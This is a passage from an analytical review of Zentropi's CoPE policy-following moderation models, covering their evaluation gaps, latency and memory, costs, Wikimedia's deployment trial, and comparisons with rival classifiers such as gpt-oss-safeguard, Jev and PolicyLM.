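The biggest worry is that Zentropi made the test labels in much the same way as the training labels, so consistent labelling errors can count in CoPE's favour. If the labels consistently ignore an exemption, CoPE will learn to ignore it too and its answers will count as correct, while a rival that applies the exemption correctly will lose recall. Zentropi reports no independent check of the test labels.

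Outsiders can't check CoPE's test results because the posts, policies and labels are private. Chakrabarti and colleagues say they released the model so that others could replicate their results, but the weights alone aren't enough for that, and Zentropi listed no public datasets on Hugging Face in mid-2026.

Zentropi says that public benchmarks rarely publish the policy their raters used. The raters may have been told only to "label hate speech". If CoPE disagrees with one of their labels, it may be wrong, or it may be following a different definition. That is a good reason for Zentropi to build its own test, but it doesn't explain why the whole test has to stay private. Zentropi could publish a few hundred examples so that people can judge the labels for themselves, and hold back the rest so that nobody trains on them.

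All the detailed accuracy results are for English. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that platforms working in other languages must choose between an untested system and less effective tools. They planned to train and test in more languages, but the CoPE-B-A4B card still describes the model as optimised for US English and lists multilingual support as future work.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also had not carried out a systematic fairness audit across demographic groups or cultures. Zentropi wrote that "comprehensive bias evaluation is still ongoing" on the CoPE-A card in December 2024 and again on the CoPE-B-A4B card in May 2026. An overall F1 score can easily hide bias against one group. For example, if a model wrongly flags 10% of 100 harmless posts in a minority dialect and 2% of 900 other harmless posts, its overall false alarm rate is only 2.8%, but dialect speakers are five times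 as likely to have a harmless post flagged. Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that contradictory training might reduce some biases because it discourages fixed cultural assumptions, but they say this still needs testing.

There is even less evidence on images. On the card for the multimodal model, Zentropi claims the model is at least as accurate as frontier models on text, images and video, but the test behind the claim used only text. Zentropi says it knows of no standard benchmark for judging images against a user's policy. In January 2026, it demonstrated an earlier image model with a policy for spotting cats. The model got a perfect score, but this is little evidence of how well it would handle harder cases such as medical nudity.

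The comparison models are also out of date. Zentropi's November table still used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, according to the release dates in PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), a leaderboard for tax and benefit calculations. The newer models may well follow policies better, but that isn't a safe assumption, given how far Claude Opus 4.6 trails gpt-oss-120b.

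Apart from Wikimedia's trial, which the next section covers, no outside organisation appears to have published an accuracy test of any CoPE model. Because the weights are open, a research group could run one. It could write two conflicting policies on a subject outside Zentropi's seven areas, have several people label the same posts under each policy, and count how often CoPE's label changes when theirs do.

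## How fast is CoPE, and what have practitioners made of it?

CoPE's second generation can usually return a label in under a tenth of a second, which is fast enough to check a post before it appears. The best outside evidence comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, which tried two CoPE models in 2026 and put one on its production servers. Its engineers measured speed but don't appear to have published anything on accuracy. Most of the praise for CoPE comes from Zentropi, its partners and its customers.

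### Why a one-token answer is quick

A language model first processes the prompt, whose tokens the GPU can handle in parallel. That produces the first output token, and each later token takes another pass through the model. CoPE outputs only one token, so it needs no further passes.

Suppose a model takes 30 milliseconds to read a prompt and produce the first token, then 10 milliseconds for each further token. A one-token answer takes 30 ms, while a 100-token answer takes 30 + 99 × 10, or 1,020 ms. Models that reason in writing can be even slower. Zentropi points out that some write thousands of tokens per decision.

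Reading time increases with the length of the prompt. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it reads, so CoPE-A needs about 18 trillion operations for a 1,000-token prompt. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre GPU, peaks at 312 trillion operations a second, and a reasonable guess is that it reaches half of that in practice. At that rate, 1,000 tokens take about 0.12 seconds and 8,000 tokens take nearly a second. CoPE-B-A4B has less than half as many active parameters, so it should read faster even though the whole model is much larger.

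### How the speed and size claims hold up

Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE-A answers in under 200 ms on an A100. By the estimate above, that is realistic if the policy and post total no more than about 1,700 tokens. It isn't realistic near the model's 8,000-token limit unless the server has already processed the policy and stored the result.

They also write that a model must respond within 100 ms to filter content in real time, and a latency under 200 ms doesn't show that CoPE-A does.

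The hardware claim has changed between accounts. In Tech Policy Press, Willner gives the figure of under 200 ms for "a single consumer GPU" and adds that the system runs on a regular computer. Chakrabarti and colleagues give the L40S as an example of a consumer GPU, but both it and the A100 are data-centre cards.

CoPE-A can probably run on a high-end gaming card with 24 GB of memory. Its roughly 9.2 billion parameters take up about 17.2 GiB at two bytes each, which leaves a few gigabytes for the prompt. Most home computers have far less GPU memory.

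CoPE-B-A4B doesn't fit on such a card. Its weights take up 52 GB, and Zentropi recommends a single 80 GB GPU. Zentropi also advertises "consumer-GPU inference cost", which is a fair description of the computation per token, but the buyer still has to pay for the memory. Storing each weight in four bits would cut the total to about 13 GB. Zentropi lists compressed versions as future work, and someone would have to test how much accuracy they lose.

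The claim that CoPE-A is 1% of the size of frontier models is the hardest to check, because OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4o, the frontier model in the comparison. CoPE-A has nine billion parameters, so GPT-4o would need 900 billion for the claim to hold. CoPE-A is surely much smaller than GPT-4o, but the exact percentage is a guess.

### What a check costs

Zentropi's November 2026 price list gives $0.01 per million tokens for CoPE-B-S1, $0.03 for gpt-oss-120b, $0.042 for Jev and $2.50 for GPT-5.4. Suppose a forum checks 10 million posts a month, each 100 tokens long, against a 1,000-token policy. That makes 11 billion tokens, which would cost $110 with CoPE-B-S1, $330 with gpt-oss-120b, $462 with Jev and $27,500 with GPT-5.4.

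The real gaps in cost could be larger, because Zentropi lists one price per model, apparently for input, and a model that writes out its reasoning also incurs charges for output. They could also be smaller, because many providers discount prompts that share the same beginning, as these would.

Chakrabarti and colleagues say that frontier models often cost cents per call. At the listed price, reading one of these prompts with GPT-5.4 costs about a quarter of a cent, not counting any reasoning, which is still far too much for most forums.

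To mark its second birthday, Zentropi offered the first two trillion CoPE-B-S1 tokens free through Parasail, a cloud company that hosts the model. At the regular price, that gift is worth $20,000. It would cover about 1.8 billion of the checks in the example, which says a lot about how cheap this kind of labelling has become. (A launch price may not last, of course.)

### Wikimedia's trial

Wikimedia wanted a model to filter some of the noise out of its wikis and give moderators clearer signals of abuse. Its engineers first tried OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which reasons in writing before it answers. They report in their public task log, *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, that a request of about 200 tokens took around a second, during which the model wrote about 100 tokens.

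Wikimedia's engineers turned to CoPE-A in March 2026. According to Wikimedia's *Deploy CoPE-A on LiftWing*, the weights took up 17.27 GiB of GPU memory, against 14.3 GiB for the OpenAI model, which has more parameters but stores them in compressed form. Lift Wing is Wikimedia's service for hosting machine-learning models. Because CoPE-A gives only a yes or no, the engineers wondered whether it was worth pursuing.

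The memory problem was a misunderstanding. Wikimedia had divided its production GPUs into 24 GB partitions, which were large enough for the full model, but an engineer thought they were 16 GB. The engineer spent about eight hours of computing time compressing the weights from 17.21 GB to 9.65 GB, and the serving software then could not run the compressed model on the test GPU.

CoPE-A handled requests of under 500 tokens, but when the engineers sent policies of close to 8,000 tokens, the server froze without crashing or logging an error. They capped the input at 4,096 tokens, about half the advertised limit, and the server then processed everything they sent. They hadn't found the cause at that point, but it may have been Wikimedia's setup rather than the model, since the weights left little of the 24 GB of memory free.

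The engineers had better results with CoPE-B-A4B. Wikimedia's *Deploy CoPE-B-A4B on LiftWing* records that in June they first ran it with a general-purpose software library, and a short spam message took 161 ms. They then switched to vLLM, software designed for serving language models, and the same message took 42 ms. Each figure comes from a single request, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the serving software can affect speed as much as the model does.

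Their load test used policies from the team that planned to use the model. The server answered all 3,830 requests at about 32 a second, which would be about 2.8 million a day.

| Share of requests | Answered within |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36 ms |
| 90% | 76 ms |
| 95% | 100 ms |
| 99% | 280 ms |
| 99.9% | 740 ms |

So CoPE-B-A4B met the 100 ms standard for about 95% of requests. The slowest took about 1.55 seconds.

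The test conditions were fairly undemanding. The test at 32 requests a second lasted only two minutes, and at an average latency of 48 ms, the server was handling about 1.5 requests at a time (32 × 0.048). Waits could be longer during a sudden surge in posts.

The server also used prefix caching, so it could process a policy once and reuse the result for every post checked against it. Wikimedia engineers called prefix caching a "big win" for the same reason in a separate plan for speeding up the OpenAI model. The 36 ms figure is therefore a good guide for a platform that applies a few fixed policies to many posts, but it doesn't show how long the first check against a new policy takes.

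The engineers then moved CoPE-B-A4B to production, where tools inside Wikimedia's network can call it. The move shows that Wikimedia found the model fast and stable enough to host. Wikimedia doesn't appear to have published any accuracy results since, or said whether the model checks live edits. It took the OpenAI model off its test servers in June without giving a reason, and the engineers may simply have needed the GPU.

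One exchange in the log suggests some caution about the scores. The engineers tested a policy against spam, phishing and deceptive links on a post advertising the writer's "new blog" of app reviews, with a link in the bio. CoPE-B-A4B rated the post 99.999% safe. The label may be right, but plenty of moderators would hesitate over it. The team that planned to use the model asked to keep the plain 0 or 1 alongside the probabilities "until we have more confidence in the confidence scores".

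Language could be a bigger obstacle, because Wikipedia exists in hundreds of languages and Zentropi has optimised CoPE for US English. While testing the OpenAI model, Wikimedia's engineers concluded that they might need their own benchmarks, built from real Wikipedia policies in each language. They would need such benchmarks for CoPE too.

### Other users and partners

Runway, which makes AI video generators, is the clearest named commercial user of CoPE. Its new models stream video to the user as they create it, so there is no finished clip to check first. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system that checks the user's input, then sends frames from the live stream to CoPE-B and stops the stream if a frame breaks the rules. Finally, the system checks the whole video before anyone can download it.

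McDowell says the CoPE-B check takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the worst content, but borderline requests sometimes produced a glimpse of nudity before the stream stopped. This is evidence that half a second can be fast enough for some real-time work, despite the 100 ms standard. McDowell gives no error rates, so the tests don't show how accurate the check is, and Runway has reasons to present its safety system well.

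ROOST tested CoPE-B-A4B when it welcomed the model in May 2026 and found that calls stayed "comfortably sub-second" on commodity GPUs, even with long policies. It recommended the model for small teams and high-volume checks, and thanked Zentropi for the rigour and transparency of its model card. But ROOST hosts the community that CoPE-B was joining and calls Zentropi a partner, so the welcome is closer to a colleague's endorsement than a review. In the same post, ROOST says practitioners still lack reliable benchmarks for choosing between safety models.

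ROOST's moderation software, Coop, can use CoPE as one of the signals in a rule. The integration calls CoPE-A through Zentropi's hosted service, so a platform needs a Zentropi account even though it could download the model. ROOST warns that Coop cuts off text beyond 8,000 tokens, so it could miss a violation near the end of a very long document.

The fullest account of writing a policy for CoPE is Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy*, which Vys, a child-safety group, produced in partnership with Zentropi. It covers teenagers' posts about suicide and self-harm. Vys sorted content into four zones, from "always remove" to "allow", and wrote one policy for ages 13 to 15 and another for ages 13 to 17. Under the first policy, the platform always removes a post expressing active suicidal thoughts, while under the second it leaves the post up behind a warning and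 keeps it out of recommendations. CoPE answers only yes or no, so a platform would need to ask a separate question for each boundary between zones.

To test the policies, Vys labelled more than 1,100 posts, including extra "always remove" cases because these are rare in real traffic. This is sensible, but it makes precision look better than it will be in use. For example, a model might catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 2% of harmless posts. In a test set with 300 violations and 800 harmless posts, it would flag 270 posts correctly and 16 wrongly, for a precision of 94%. If only one live post in 1,000 is a violation, then among 100,000 posts it would flag 90 correctly and 1,998 wrongly, and precision would drop to about 4%. A CoPE policy tuned on a balanced sample is likely to show a similar drop in use.

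In an essay for Tech Policy Press, Willner, speaking for Zentropi, describes building a labeller in about an hour to block requests to undress people in photos, using real examples from X. He says it works well on those examples, but that he hasn't tried it on a second set, where he expects lower accuracy. According to Zentropi, he also presented its policy-rewriting method at TrustCon, a conference for trust and safety workers. Zentropi doesn't report how the audience responded.

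Zentropi says that some of the world's largest websites already use CoPE in production, but doesn't name them. Public interest in the weights looks modest. The CoPE-B-A4B page showed 582 downloads in a month, while gpt-oss-safeguard had passed 40,000 a month soon after its launch, according to ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action*. But downloads are a crude measure, and they exclude people who use Zentropi's hosted service.

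Civil-society groups have criticised automated moderation without singling out CoPE. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that early in the pandemic the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for highly transparent systems. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* stresses the need to interpret posts in context. Both points apply to CoPE to some extent. Its output of 0 or 1 tells a user very little about why a post disappeared, and it can't consider earlier messages in a thread unless the platform includes them in the prompt.

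### CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard?

The main practical alternative to CoPE has been gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can read its reasoning and set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025).

A model's written reasoning helps most when a policy isn't working. If the model flags a news report about drug smuggling, a policy writer can see that it relied on the clause about "enabling distribution" and add an exception. With CoPE, the writer has to guess which clause was responsible, change it and try again. Written reasoning also gives a moderator a starting point for reviewing an appeal, although it may leave out what decided the answer.

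The drawback of gpt-oss-safeguard is that it can take too much time and computing power to run on all of a platform's content, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI has the same problem with its internal version, so in areas such as self-harm it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to the reasoning model. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Such a classifier may suit a platform whose rules rarely change.

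ROOST likewise suggests using a fast model first and a slower one for hard cases. The saving can be large. At Wikimedia's speeds, and handling one post at a time, a million posts would take the OpenAI model about 278 hours and CoPE-B-A4B about 10 hours. If CoPE passed on the least certain 5%, the total would be about 24 hours. (Wikimedia used different GPUs for the two models, and both would go faster with many posts at once, so these figures only give a rough idea.)

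This arrangement misses the fast model's confident mistakes, because only uncertain answers go to the slower model. CoPE-B-A4B puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as it did with the blog advert, so fairly few of its mistakes may be among the uncertain answers. A platform would do well to send the slower model a random sample of confident answers too.

### Jev, PolicyLM and other decision models

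CoPE's competition grew quickly in autumn 2026. TypeSafe AI released the decision model Jev in September, and OpenAI and Amazon soon followed with their own, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Сизов, 2026). Like CoPE, these models are faster than models that write out their reasoning.

In October, the moderation company Musubi released a more direct rival, PolicyLM-1.7B. It reads a platform's own policy and scores several categories in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), a joint announcement by ROOST and Musubi, describes it as fast enough for live chat. Сизов reports that Musubi is aiming for under 50 ms per message. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights would take about 3.4 GB, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

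| Model | Answer | Reported latency | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-A-9B | Yes or no | Under 200 ms on an A100, per Zentropi | 17.3 GiB |
| CoPE-B-A4B | Yes or no | Median 36 ms on an MI300X, per Wikimedia | 47.4 GiB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Label with reasoning | About 1 s on an MI210, per Wikimedia | 14.3 GiB |
| PolicyLM-1.7B | Scores for several categories | Under 50 ms, per Musubi | About 3.4 GB (estimate) |
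| Jev | Probabilities for set answers | – | Hosted only |

Zentropi released CoPE-B-S1 in response to Jev. It accepts requests in the same format, so developers can switch from Jev with only small code changes. It has two main advantages over Jev: platforms can run it on their own servers, which matters for private messages, and it did better on Zentropi's own steerability benchmark. PolicyLM can also run locally, but there seems to be no published comparison between it and any CoPE model.

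A moderation team that replaced Jev with CoPE-B-S1 would need to recalibrate its thresholds, even though the two models share a format. *Not everything needs an LLM* (Yoon, 2026) describes how the software company PostHog uses decision models such as Jev, and reports that the right thresholds changed even between two versions of the same model. PostHog had to recalibrate on hand-labelled data before it let the new version act.

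Yoon's account also shows that a fast first check can work well. PostHog uses a decision model to score summaries of user sessions for personal information, and sends those scoring 0.4 or more to a larger model for rewriting. The threshold is low because a missed name is worse than an unnecessary rewrite. In production, 98.7% of summaries skip the larger model. Yoon advises asking such models only questions they can answer at face value, which is also good advice for anyone writing a CoPE policy.

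ROOST and Musubi held a workshop on 27 October where participants could run their own rules through several open models, including PolicyLM. ROOST's *Does a model follow your rules?* (2026) asked each person to bring rules for one topic and three to five examples. That many examples is enough to expose a badly worded rule but far too few to rank the models. ROOST planned to publish anonymised observations but doesn't appear to have done so yet.
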